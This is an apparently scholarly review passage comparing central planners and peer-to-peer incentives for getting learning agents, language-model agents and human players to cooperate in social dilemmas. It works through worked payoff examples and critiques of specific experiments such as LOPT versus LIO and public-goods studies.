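When the possible gains are 2 and 4, the average is close to both, so the official does better. When they are 0 and 6, the official fines agent 2 for harmless defections and charges too little for harmful ones. Agent 1 offers nothing when it has nothing to gain and 3 when it has 6 to gain, so bargaining does better, although the low offers still lose some good deals. The variance of agent 1's gain is 1 in the first row and 9 in the second, and in this example the two methods do equally well when it is 3.

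The official's other advantage is that it can compel people to take part. When both sides have private information, a scheme that reaches the efficient outcome may leave someone worse off, and that person will refuse to join if they can. Agents in Yang and colleagues' experiments could not reject peer payments, so this problem did not arise.

Maskin replies that the inefficiency in Farrell's argument comes from monopoly power and would also arise with ordinary private goods. The grower can bid low because the beekeeper has no other customer. With many growers and many beekeepers, individual differences average out, and everyone can trade at a single price. In Maskin's example, an extra bee costs its keeper between 1 and 3. At a price of about 1.54, the number of bees keepers offer almost exactly matches the number growers want, without government involvement.

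The agreement works if beekeepers can control whose trees their bees visit. If the bees fly everywhere, a grower who refuses to sign gets nearly the same pollination for free. This is the same second-order free-riding that weakened peer incentives in larger groups.

In Maskin's solution, the government only has to require growers outside the contract to pay the same fee as those who pay under it. In the version of his example with uncontrolled bees, the efficient contract pays keepers 1.5 for each extra bee, and about a quarter of them accept. Three-quarters of the growers, chosen at random, pay 0.5 each, which covers the cost. Growers do better by signing, because they then have a one-in-four chance of paying nothing, while those outside the contract always pay 0.5. The government doesn't have to know what pollination is worth, because the parties set the fee.

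The argument relies on a large group agreeing on the contract with the highest total surplus. Maskin acknowledges that many other contracts are possible when nobody can be excluded, and that institutions or traditions would have to single out the best one.

### A promise that nobody has to pay for

An outsider can sometimes change the outcome with much less power than Pigou's tax authority. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider an outsider who can only promise non-negative payments that depend on what the players do. The players trust these promises, but the outsider can't fine anyone, forbid any action or change the rules.

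In their opening example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider, and sharing a provider halves its speed:

| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 uses fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 uses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The outsider wants the two agents to choose different providers. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. Fast is now better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does (13 instead of 4 if agent 2 chooses fast, 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 chooses slow). Slow is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does (4 instead of 3 if agent 1 chooses fast, 12 instead of 6 if agent 1 chooses slow). Agent 1 therefore chooses fast and agent 2 chooses slow, so the outsider owes neither payment.

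Monderer and Tennenholtz call this a 0-implementation. A *k*-implementation is a set of promises that leads rational players to a desired outcome and costs the outsider at most *k*. The players need only avoid dominated actions, meaning those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. To secure one particular outcome in a finite game, the lowest possible cost is

*k* = the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by deviating alone from that outcome

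A planner never has to pay what it promises for combinations of actions other than the intended one, because the agents don't end up choosing them. It can therefore secure an outcome that is already an equilibrium at no cost.

The formula explains some differences between the games in Baumann and colleagues' experiments. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in Stag Hunt, so the outsider can promise 2 to anyone who cooperates while the other defects and never have to pay. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent could gain 1 by defecting from mutual cooperation, so the outsider must pay at least 2 in total every time they play. This raises welfare from 2 to 6. If a lone defector earns 5, the minimum payment rises to 4, which equals the entire welfare gain.

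The approach works only if the outsider can see what the players do and the players trust it to pay. Private information makes this harder. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that an outsider who doesn't know the players' values generally can't secure an outcome for free, although some auctions are an exception. Learners add another difficulty because they may have to receive a promised payment before they respond to it.

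### Steering agents that are still learning

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) measures the effect of that difficulty. An outside mediator knows the game but not how the players choose their actions. All it knows about their learning is an upper limit on each player's regret (the total reward lost by not always playing the best single action), and this limit must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The mediator wants play to approach a chosen equilibrium while its average payment per round shrinks toward zero.

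Stag Hunt shows why this is possible. If the mediator promises 2 to a lone cooperator, an agent loses exactly 1 each time it defects, whatever the other agent does. If each agent's regret is at most the square root of the number of rounds, it can defect at most 100 times in 10,000 rounds. The mediator pays only when one agent defects and the other cooperates, so it pays at most 400 in total, or 0.04 per round. Over a million rounds, the limit falls to 0.004 per round, although the total can reach 4,000.

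The paper proves that steering is impossible in general if the mediator's total budget is fixed, however large, so total payments must be able to grow. Learners could otherwise use up the budget and then return to their old equilibrium without exceeding the limit on their regret. As with Yorulmaz and Başar's planner, average payments can vanish only if the target is already an equilibrium. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, so it requires average payments that do not vanish.

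*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* studies the reverse case, in which the agents already know how to play and the planner has to learn what they want. One application is pollution that crosses borders. The dynamics are linear because each season's emissions add to a shared stock of pollution in fixed proportions. Each country's costs are quadratic, rising with the square of its own control effort and the square of the gap between the pollution level and the level it prefers. The planner can tax or subsidize each agent based on the state of the environment and the agent's own action.

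If the planner knew everyone's preferences, it could choose payments that sum to zero and make the social optimum the only equilibrium. The paper describes all the payment rules that achieve this. When the planner doesn't know the preferences, it estimates them from the agents' behavior and sets payments as if the estimates were correct. It also adds small random changes to the payments, because agents' reactions reveal more about their preferences, and reduces these changes over time. The average welfare loss and average budget imbalance shrink to zero.

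The guaranteed speed depends heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe the environment. With one number, such as a single pollution level, halving the bound on welfare losses takes about 8 times as many seasons, and halving the bound on the budget imbalance takes about 64 times as many. With three numbers, halving these bounds takes about 128 and 16,384 times as many seasons, respectively. These are worst-case guarantees, so actual progress could be faster.

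This planner can achieve both efficiency and a balanced budget when preferences are private, a combination Green and Laffont ruled out, because it does so only in the long run and under much stronger assumptions than theirs. The planner must already know how the environment responds to actions and which outcome is best for society, and the agents must play an exact equilibrium every season. They must also treat each season separately, so that they never disguise their preferences to influence later payments. A country that looked further ahead could cut its emissions less than it otherwise would in the early seasons, so that the planner would overestimate its costs and offer it larger subsidies later.

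## Which arrangement reached higher welfare when both were tested?

The planner reached higher welfare in the most direct comparison. Hua and colleagues tested their central tax planner, LOPT, against LIO, in which each agent learns what rewards to give the others. In Escape Room, where they also tested the decentralized version of LIO, whose agents model one another from observed behavior, both arrangements came close to the best possible score. In two-agent Cleanup, LOPT did well and LIO did badly. But on one of the Cleanup maps, selfish agents without any incentives also came close to the best score, so LIO's failure on that map is poor evidence that peers are worse than a planner at solving a dilemma.

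### How LOPT sets its taxes

At every step, the planner chooses a tax rate θᵢ and an allowance share δᵢ for each agent *i*. If rᵢ is the agent's extrinsic reward at that step, its incentive is

Fᵢ = −θᵢ × rᵢ + δᵢ × (θ₁ × r₁ + ... + θₙ × rₙ)

The first term takes a percentage of the agent's reward, and the second gives the agent its share of everything collected. In two-agent Escape Room, the puller earns −1 and the agent that leaves earns 10. A 20% tax on the leaver raises 2. If the puller gets all of it, the puller ends with 1 and the leaver with 8, and the total is still 9.

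Taxing a negative reward gives reward back to the agent. At a rate of 100%, an agent that pulls the lever alone gets back the 1 it lost, and whoever holds the allowance shares loses that 1 instead. The planner can therefore penalize an agent for standing at the start while another pulls the lever.

The planner can also keep tax receipts in a "bank" and pay them out later, which is useful in Cleanup because agents may clean when nobody is picking apples. The planner learns by ordinary policy gradients, with the agents' total reward as its own.

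### What the two theorems leave open

Hua and colleagues measure an agent's externality as the welfare lost when everyone else acts optimally and that agent does not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives a total of 6 and a single defection gives 4, so the charge for defecting is 2. Pigou's charge would be 3, because it counts the harm to the other agent without subtracting the defector's gain of 1.

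This matters when defecting is more tempting. If a lone defector earns 5 instead of 4, its victim still loses 3, but welfare falls by only 1. A charge of 1 leaves the defector with 4, which is more than the 3 it would earn by cooperating, so it keeps defecting. A charge of 3 would leave it with only 2, so it would stop.

According to the first theorem, some combination of tax and allowance rates always reproduces the charge. The theorem assumes that the other agents' actions are a fixed part of the environment and that the planner taxes an agent only at steps when the agent's reward isn't zero. In the proof, the tax rate is the charge divided by the agent's reward, so it can exceed 100%, the highest rate LOPT's planner can set. For instance, when both agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each earns 1, so a Pigovian tax of 3 would be a rate of 300%.

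According to the second theorem, a planner that maximizes welfare sets incentives "qualitatively equivalent" to the optimal Pigovian tax. The theorem leaves out how the agents influence one another, even though that influence matters in a social dilemma. In the proof, equivalence means only that an agent no longer gains from the harmful action. Any fine above 1 meets that condition in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, so the theorem doesn't show that the planner learns the size of the externality. The theorem also assumes that the planner already maximizes welfare, which training may not achieve.

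These gaps are a reason to doubt that LOPT's tax rates measure externalities. They don't undermine the experimental results, because the planner trains on welfare and never uses the measure.

### What happened in the experiments

Hua and colleagues present their results as learning curves, without final scores, and don't state how many runs they made. Their descriptions support this summary:

| Test | LOPT | LIO | Selfish learners, no incentives |
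| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escape Room, 2 and 3 agents | Best score, stable | Near the best, with fluctuations | Failed |
| Cleanup, 2 agents, 7×7 map | Near the best | Poor | Near the best |
| Cleanup, 2 agents, 10×10 map | Near the best | Poor | Ahead of some methods that change rewards |
| The same 10×10 map, agents cannot turn | Stable | Unstable | Not described |
| Cleanup, 5 agents, 18×25 map | Best of four methods | Not tested | Below LOPT |

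The best possible Escape Room totals are 9 with two agents and 8 with three, though the paper's text swaps them. LOPT's agents consistently finished in one step, with the right number at the lever and the rest at the door. LIO's agents sometimes "betrayed" one another, as Hua and colleagues put it, and their scores dipped when they did.

### How much of the gap comes from central planning?

Training settings could explain much of the difference in Escape Room. Hua and colleagues gave LIO the settings from the 2020 paper that introduced it, which call for slower learning and more random exploration than LOPT's:

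| Escape Room setting | LOPT | LIO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Episodes until exploration reaches its minimum | 100 | 1,000 |
| Minimum exploration, 2 agents | 5% | 10% |
| Minimum exploration, 3 agents | 5% | 30% |

At 30% exploration, an agent picks one of its three actions at random 30% of the time, and two-thirds of those picks are wrong. If three LIO agents had learned perfect policies, all three would make the intended move 51% of the time, compared with 90% for three LOPT agents. If the learning curves include exploratory moves, some of the betrayals were random moves by agents that had already learned to cooperate.

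In Cleanup, the biggest problem is that Hua and colleagues removed a restriction on movement. Yang and colleagues (2020) had fixed the direction agents face, which made the dilemma harder because an agent had to leave the apples to clean. When agents can turn, they can aim the cleaning beam at the river while standing among the apples, and the two are close together on a 7×7 map. Agents then give up much less to clean, which probably explains why selfish learners did so well.

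That still doesn't explain why LIO did worse than no incentives at all. One likely reason is tuning. Apart from a smaller bonus for randomness on the 10×10 map, LIO's listed settings are those that Yang and colleagues used for agents that couldn't turn. Another is that badly trained incentives could outweigh the game's own rewards, since an LIO agent can give out up to 2 per step, while an apple is worth 1. The basic learning algorithm probably differed too, because LOPT's settings match those of PPO, a newer policy-gradient method, while LIO used a simpler actor-critic method. But plain actor-critic agents also did well on the 7×7 map, so the algorithm can't be the whole explanation.

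The fairest Cleanup test used the 10×10 map with turning disabled, and LIO was unstable there. The test had the same map size, apple growth rate and waste threshold as an experiment in which Yang and colleagues found, over five runs, that LIO agents approached the score of a centrally trained pair. LIO may be fragile, or the new implementation may differ in a way that affects the results. Hua and colleagues did not release their code with the paper, so the disagreement is hard to resolve.

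Ordinary learners in two-agent Cleanup tend to compete for apples. LOPT can also make this less rewarding by taxing apples. LIO agents can only give rewards, so a harvester can reward its partner for cleaning but can't penalize it for taking apples. This difference could account for a good part of the gap on the 10×10 map. Other peer methods do allow penalties, however, so it isn't a difference between planners and peers in general.

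Two other differences probably matter less:

- **Information.** The planner sees the whole map and everyone's actions and rewards. But in two-agent Cleanup, each LIO agent's own view already spans the map, and standard LIO can read its partner's parameters, which LOPT's planner can't. Extra information is therefore unlikely to explain much here. It could matter more on the five-agent map, which is too large for one agent's view to cover.
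- **Who pays.** Harvesters under LOPT lose part of their reward to taxes, while an LIO harvester keeps the full reward for its apples and faces only a tiny penalty on giving. Welfare counts only extrinsic reward, so neither arrangement loses points for its payments. If anything, this made giving easier for LIO.

The five-agent test would have been the most informative, but Hua and colleagues left out LIO. They compared LOPT with PPO and with two methods that give agents extra internal rewards. They chose those two methods because they had scaled better. Under LOPT, one agent only cleaned, two did both jobs, and two only harvested. The planner taxed the two full-time harvesters heavily and gave the cleaner large allowances. If the agents had rewarded each other instead, each harvester would have had a reason to let the others reward the cleaner. The test shows that a planner can make all the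 harvesters contribute, but it doesn't show how well LIO agents would have done.

### The same behavior can score 26 or 28

Suppose two of five agents in Escape Room pull the lever, three leave, and each puller receives 1.1. The game produces 28 in every case, but the balances depend on who pays:

| | Three leavers | Two pullers | Agents' total | Planner's balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
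| Before any payment | 30 | −2 | 28 | 0 |
| Planner creates the payment | 30 | 0.2 | 30.2 | −2.2 |
| Leavers pay | 27.8 | 0.2 | 28 | 0 |

When the planner gives the incentives, Yang and colleagues (2022) would report 25.8, because they subtract what the planner gives but don't add what the pullers receive. When peers give the incentives, each one is subtracted from one agent and added to another, so the total stays at 28. The 2020 paper counted incentives this second way when it plotted each agent's extrinsic reward plus incentives received minus incentives given. Comparing 25.8 for a planner with 28 for peers would show a gap of about 2 between groups that behaved identically. With ten agents and five pullers, the gap would be about 5.

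The deduction accounts for wasteful payments, which the extrinsic total alone leaves out. A planner that paid 2 to each of the five agents could also produce 28, but it would score 18 after the deduction.

The accounting can also affect what a planner learns. Yang and colleagues (2022) charged their ordinary reinforcement learning planner for its payments in the episode when it made them, while any benefit arrived later. This created an immediate incentive to pay nothing. LOPT's planner also uses ordinary reinforcement learning, but it moves reward between agents, so paying doesn't lower its score. This may be why it solved Escape Room, where the earlier planner usually failed, although the studies also differed in other ways.

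### A regulator for data sharing

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2021), in *Data sharing games*, tested a taxing regulator and a decentralized remedy in the same Prisoner's Dilemma. A citizen decides whether to supply good data, and a company decides whether to pay for the data and protect it. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 6 and its partner gets 0. These are the approximate average rewards per player:

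| Condition | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Two selfish learners | 1 |
| Regulator choosing a tax of 0%, 15%, 30% or 50% | Slowly falls to 1 |
| Regulator choosing any tax up to 50% | 3 |
| The same, plus a temporary bonus of 1 each for mutual cooperation | Close to 5 |
| Citizen that models a tit-for-tat company | 5 |

The regulator taxes rewards and returns the money in equal shares. At a tax rate of *x*, a lone defector ends with 6 − 3*x* and its partner with 3*x*. Cooperating is better against a cooperator when 6 − 3*x* is below 5, and against a defector when 3*x* is above 1, so both conditions require a rate above one-third. Of the regulator's four rates, only 50% is high enough, since a 30% tax still leaves a lone defector with 5.1. If the regulator tries all four equally often, the average tax is about 24%, which is below that threshold, so the players probably learned to defect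 before the regulator could discover that the highest rate worked.

The more flexible regulator prevented mutual defection, but its score of 3 does not prove that the players cooperated. Two players who chose at random would also average 3, as would a pair in which one always exploited the other. Gallego and colleagues conclude that taxes are not sufficient, but their own analysis of the one-round game shows that a high enough tax is, so the problem was how the regulator learned.

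The bonus lasted for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds. Players kept cooperating after it ended if the taxes continued, but cooperation declined without taxes.

The decentralized remedy scored an average of 5, compared with 3 for the taxing regulator. It wasn't a peer incentive, because the two sides paid each other nothing and the company followed a fixed tit-for-tat rule, cooperating first and then copying the citizen's last move. When the company always defected instead, the citizen learned to defect too, and the average fell to 1. The regulator had the harder task of managing two selfish learners.

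### Comparisons among language-model agents

The closest match for this question among language-model agents is a simulated market. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 trade three goods over 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one good. Making a unit lowered its utility by 1 and consuming a unit of either other good raised it by 3, so an agent that made two units and traded both gained 4 in a round. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The prompt told every agent to care only about its own utility.

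Ng and Shen compared eight conditions, gradually adding up to 16 scripted troublemakers. Two resemble the arrangements compared here. Under peer sanctions, an agent could give up some of its own utility to punish another. Under top-down governance, an automatic monitor watched the market and a controller imposed escalating penalties. The other six were communication alone, public reputation scores, binding contracts, a court, the freedom to change trading partners, and mediation.

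Mediation produced higher welfare than either governance or sanctions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) concludes that preventing defection works better than punishing it. The mediator carries out trades that agents delegate to it, so neither side can keep the other's goods without delivering its own. Enforcement is central, but the agents propose and vote on the mediator's rules, and each decides whether to use it. The mediator also doesn't change any rewards. Its success is therefore not evidence for having either a planner or peers set incentives.

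*CoopEval* includes contracts, which are closer to a peer incentive. They let players commit to sharing part of what they gain when another player cooperates. Each agent proposes a contract, and the group chooses one by approval voting. According to *Guardrails Between Agents*, contracts and mediation both sustained far more cooperation than repeated play or reputation. Binding peer payments can thus work well for language models, at least when the group agrees on one contract instead of each agent making its own offers.

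How well unenforced sanctions work depends heavily on the model. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. Each unit of reward or punishment cost the giver one token. Ng and Shen report that traditional language models in this study contributed 69–94% of what they could, while reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 and o3 series contributed 27–63%. Those models are now old, but the spread shows that testing a central authority on one model and peer sanctions on another would be very misleading.

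Some language models may not need incentives to cooperate. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) had models play a repeated public-goods game, in which contributions help the whole group. Seven of the eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same, and one contributed less. Contributions from simulated players who contribute when others do fell from 48% of their endowment to 7%, much as people's do. By contrast, Ng and Shen report that all the models in *CoopEval* defected without a mechanism to support cooperation. A mechanism may appear useless in one game because there was no problem for it to solve, as on the 7×7 Cleanup map.

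Other studies cover only part of the comparison. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) tests central allocation and a Pigovian tax in a simulated farming community, but not alongside peer payments. Among the versions in which the community survived, the one with a tax setting of 0.25 produced the most wealth. The same model without the tax left downstream households worse off.

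In *Internal vs. External* (2026), an evolutionary search produced a rule that players should spend a token to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10. Deliberation among agents produced a rule that the system would "automatically" deduct any shortfall. But the simulation had no overseer to make the deduction, so agents read the rule and decided whether to comply. Comparing the two rules would therefore test peer punishment against voluntary compliance, not against a central authority.

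### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test would change only whose returns the incentives are meant to raise. Two existing methods, the planner MetaGrad and LIO, would suit such a test because they differ mainly in this respect. Yang and colleagues (2022) describe MetaGrad as the centralized counterpart of LIO, but their experiments don't include LIO. In separate studies, both methods came close to the best score in two-agent Escape Room and in 7×7 Cleanup with two agents, so those games are too easy to show which is better.

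A better test would meet these conditions:

- Selfish learners fail in the game when they have no incentives, and at least two agents benefit from the same costly act. With a single beneficiary, peers face no problem of deciding who pays.
- Planner and peers can both reward and penalize, with the same limits and the same source of funds.
- All agents use the same learning algorithm and exploration settings, or the same language model and prompt.
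- The researchers spend equal effort tuning each method in the game they actually use.
- They report the extrinsic total separately from the cost of incentives, and give the number of runs and how many failed.

The test needs two versions that differ in what information each side has. In one, the peers would see everything the planner sees, which would isolate the effect of the planner's objective. In the other, each side would have only what separate owners would plausibly share. A planner that reached higher welfare than the peers in the first version could still do worse than them in the second if owners refused to disclose their agents' rewards.

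## What happens when people live under each arrangement?

Economists have tested central and peer punishment on people, usually in a public goods game. In this social dilemma, players decide how much of their money to put into a common fund that grows and pays out equally to everyone. Either one central authority or all the players can then fine those who contribute too little. Most of these studies cover penalties but not rewards.

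### One punisher or ten?

Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, came closest to changing only who holds the power. They divided 330 participants in Bonn into 30 populations, each with ten citizens and one randomly chosen authority. Every four rounds, citizens could move between a group where only the authority could punish, a group where citizens could punish one another, and a group without punishment. Each punishment point took 3 units from its target and cost 1 unit. Citizens who punished paid that cost themselves, while the authority's citizens shared the cost of its punishments. The authority earned its citizens' average profit before punishment, which gave it much the same goal as a planner scored on extrinsic reward.

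The researchers also varied what people could see. Before anyone punished, the members of a group and its authority received a signal of what each citizen had contributed. The signals were correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time. The table shows citizens' average profit per round:

| | 100% accurate | 90% accurate | 50% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer punishment | 31.6 | 28.8 | 25.9 |
| Central authority | 29.2 | 27.9 | 25.7 |
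| No punishment | 26.1 | 25.5 | 25.4 |

For comparison, a citizen earned 23 if nobody contributed or punished, and 35 if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished. Peers did better than the authority when signals were accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant when signals contained errors. Because citizens chose their own groups, part of the difference could come from cooperative people joining groups where peers punished.

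Citizens mostly chose peer punishment when signals were accurate and no punishment when half were wrong. At 90% accuracy, they split about evenly among the three groups. They tended to leave groups that punished contributors, and peers punished contributors more often than authorities did. At 90% accuracy, a citizen who contributed everything received an average of 0.48 punishment points from peers and 0.27 from an authority. In four of the ten populations at this accuracy, the authority punished apparent contributors less often than peers did, and its group became the most popular. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* reports a similar benefit from giving one person all the power to punish, but found no increase in cooperation.

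Errors in the signals about who contributed can make enforcement too expensive under either arrangement. In a group of five, a citizen gains 13.6 units by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. With accurate signals, a fine of 13.6 just cancels that gain, and nobody pays it once everyone contributes. If half the signals are wrong, Nicklisch and colleagues' formula raises the fine to about 30 for anyone who appears to contribute nothing. Full contributors would then often be fined by mistake. Fines and the cost of imposing them would average about 11 units per person per round, almost as much as the 12 units that full cooperation adds.

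### How much will a group pay for enforcement?

In *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011) had 260 participants in Copenhagen vote in groups of five on their arrangement. One option was an automatic fine on every point a player kept, much like a planner with a fixed tax rate. Keeping a point gained a player 0.6, so a fine of 0.8 made contributing worthwhile but a fine of 0.4 did not. Each session used one of these fines and charged each player 2 or 8 points per round to run the system, which is 10% or 40% of the 20 points that full cooperation would add to each player's earnings. The other options were peer punishment, in which a player paid 1 point to take 4 from someone else, and no punishment.

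At first, about 80% of groups voted for no punishment over peer punishment. When they faced the same choice three votes later, between half and two-thirds chose peer punishment, depending on the version of the experiment. The last vote was between peer punishment and automatic fines. Fines got a majority only when they cost little to run and were large enough to deter free-riding, and even then only 57% of groups chose them. When the larger fine cost 8 points to run, about two-thirds of groups chose peer punishment.

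Rejecting the expensive system made sense because people cooperated fairly well without it. Without punishment, players contributed about 11 of their 20 points and earned about 31. Under the larger fine, they contributed about 19 and earned about 39, but the charge of 8 cancelled the gain. Selfish learners that contributed nothing would earn only 20 without the system and about 10 points more with it, even after the charge. Voters' reluctance to pay for central enforcement is therefore weak evidence against using a planner for artificial agents.

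The design may also have made peer punishment look better than it otherwise would, because players couldn't tell who had punished them and so couldn't take targeted revenge. In a companion study, *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), groups designed their own automatic fines, which were popular and efficient when they had no up-front cost.

### Paying for police before there is a crime

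Players can also centralize punishment by paying into a common fund, much as taxpayers fund a police force. They pay before they know whether anyone will free-ride, whereas peer punishers pay only when there is someone to punish.

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) models a population whose members copy whatever earns more. A player can free-ride, stay out of the game for a payoff of 1, or contribute. Contributors can also punish individually, pay into a punishment fund, or do neither. If everyone contributes and stands ready to punish individually, each earns 2. If everyone contributes and pays into the fund, each earns 1.3, because the fund costs each player 0.7 even when nobody needs punishing.

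The outcome depends on whether punishment extends to second-order free riders, who contribute but don't help to punish. If it doesn't, peer punishers make up about 95% of a population of 100 in the long run, and players who pay into the fund make up less than 1%. If it does, those who pay into the fund take over completely. These results are for players who always copy higher earners and rarely experiment.

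A punishment fund makes second-order free riders easy to identify, because anyone can see who hasn't paid. With peer punishment, when everyone contributes, people who would punish look the same as people who never would. Sigmund and colleagues write that "Efficiency is traded for stability." Neither form of punishment becomes established in their model if players cannot opt out of the game, so the model is less relevant to environments where agents have to take part.

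Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested the model on 100 people in groups of five. Eight of the 20 groups could use both forms of punishment. Each player could contribute €0.50, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 before dividing the total among the participants. A peer punisher paid €0.50 to fine one free rider €1. Paying €0.50 into the fund added €1 to every free rider's fine. After ten rounds, the experimenters extended both kinds of fine to second-order free riders.

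People then behaved much as the model predicted. In those eight groups, a majority of players paid into the fund in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared. Even before the change, they had used the fund slightly more than peer punishment, which the model did not predict. The stability was expensive, since the fund reduces each player's earnings under full cooperation from €1.05 to €0.55.

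The claim in Traulsen and colleagues' title that people prefer a fund is too strong. If four others paid, a player who withheld €0.50 would be fined €4, so stopping alone made no sense even if everyone would have been better off stopping together. The payment took 48% of the gain from full cooperation, more than the 40% that most Copenhagen groups refused to pay. The Copenhagen groups could vote to drop the system, while players in the Traulsen experiment could only stop paying one at a time. The researchers chose an inefficient fund to match the model and to separate a preference for stability from a preference for efficiency.

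### Does it matter who chose the punisher?

Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) studied how people respond to a central punisher they have chosen. According to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives played a public goods game in which contributions were doubled. The monitor, a player with the power to punish, was chosen at random in one version and elected by the players in a secret ballot in another.

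Contributions rose under a randomly chosen monitor and rose further under an elected one. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* notes that elected and randomly chosen monitors punished similarly, even though the elected ones were disproportionately male, locally born, educated and rich. The election itself is therefore a likely reason for the further rise.

Choice can also make peer punishment work better. Markussen and colleagues put another 75 participants through common sequences of rules from their main experiment, but without any votes. The comparison for peer punishment was:

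| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group voted for peer punishment | 18.8 | 35.6 |
| Experimenters imposed it | 14.8 | 22.7 |

These averages come from only four groups that voted and six that did not, although the differences are statistically significant. Within the groups that voted for peer punishment, its supporters and opponents contributed almost equally, so the result probably doesn't come from cooperative people selecting it. Markussen and colleagues suggest that players learn from a vote that others intend to cooperate. The automatic fines that were too small to deter free-riding also seemed to work better after a vote, but the evidence was weaker. An experiment that imposed a central authority on some people and let others choose peer punishment would therefore favor peer punishment.

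People can also create a central authority from peer punishment. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players transfer their power to punish to one another. Peer punishment alone failed to overcome free-riding, but groups that could transfer power sustained cooperation, because cooperators who did not want to punish gave their power to people who would. This reduces second-order free-riding without requiring everyone to punish.

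### Learned planners tested on people

In the 2020 version of their work, Zheng and colleagues tested a tax schedule from the AI Economist on US participants. Groups of four played a simplified Gather-Trade-Build game in five-minute episodes. They played under the learned schedule, the Saez formula's schedule, the US schedule and no taxes, in random order. Participants earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the game.

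In a first batch of 58 participants, the learned schedule matched the Saez and US schedules on equality times productivity and did significantly better than no taxes. In a second batch of 57 participants, it scored significantly higher than all three alternatives on a welfare measure that gave more weight to poorer players.

This result is encouraging for a schedule trained only on simulated workers, but the experiment left out important parts of the simulation. Zheng and colleagues removed trading because they could not find an interface that people could use easily. Trade explained much of why the Saez formula fell short in the simulation, so removing it took away one of the learned tax's main advantages. The researchers also used a fixed schedule, chosen from several successful candidates, so the experiment did not test a planner that adapts to people.

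They also discarded 14 of 125 episodes because total production was below 1,000 coins. They did this to exclude games with technical problems or inactive players, but the cutoff could bias the comparison if some taxes discouraged work more than others. Some people blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI (2022)* describes a planner whose goal was to find a rule that people would vote for. Players received unequal endowments and contributed to a fund, and a rule determined how to divide the proceeds. The researchers first tested three standard rules on people. Suppose a rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins, a poor player contributes all 4 of theirs, and the fund grows by 60% to 14.4:

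| Rule | How it divides the fund | Rich player gets | Poor player gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 8 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By fraction of endowment contributed | 4.8 | 9.6 |

When everyone received an equal share, contributions declined over a ten-round game. The learned rule reduced the initial inequality, gave less to free riders, and won a majority of votes against a rule designed by people. Training a planner on votes avoids having to choose a welfare formula, a choice that affected how tax schedules ranked in the AI Economist. But a majority may vote for a rule that harms the minority, so winning the vote doesn't show that a rule maximizes welfare.

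In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) studied a common resource that lasts only if people give back enough of what they receive. They first trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained a planner on these simulated players to decide how much each one would receive. With real people, the planner produced a larger surplus than either giving without restrictions or giving only to those who reciprocated.

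The planner was more generous when resources were plentiful, and it temporarily gave defectors less instead of excluding them permanently. Koster and colleagues also turned the learned policy into a rule they could explain to players. The rule performed about as well as the original policy and was more popular.

These experiments compare learned planners with other central rules. None includes a condition where people reward or punish one another, so the experiments show that a planner trained in simulation can work for people, but not whether it works better than peer incentives.

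### Which results apply to artificial agents?

The results that depend only on payoffs should carry over best to artificial agents. Deterrence uses up much of the agents' payoffs when signals are often wrong, whether the agents are people or programs. Sigmund and colleagues' players are purely self-interested, so, based on their model, artificial agents could get stuck contributing to a punishment fund that lowers their payoffs, just as people did.

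Peer punishment is harder to carry over to artificial agents because it relies on people's willingness to punish at their own expense. Standard theory predicts that selfish players in Markussen and colleagues' game would never punish, yet 83% of participants who could do so did at least once. Dong and colleagues' learning agents gave up punishing because it reduced their own reward. The success of peer punishment among people therefore gives little reason to expect it to work among artificial agents, unless they can learn that punishing will increase their reward later or their designers build in a tendency to punish.

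Artificial agents might also avoid some of the problems people have. In Copenhagen, low contributors who had been punished tended to punish more in the next round, apparently out of revenge. A reward-maximizing learner has no desire for revenge, but it may still penalize a cooperator by mistake, while exploring, or because its reward gives it an incentive to, as Demir and colleagues' fairness term did.

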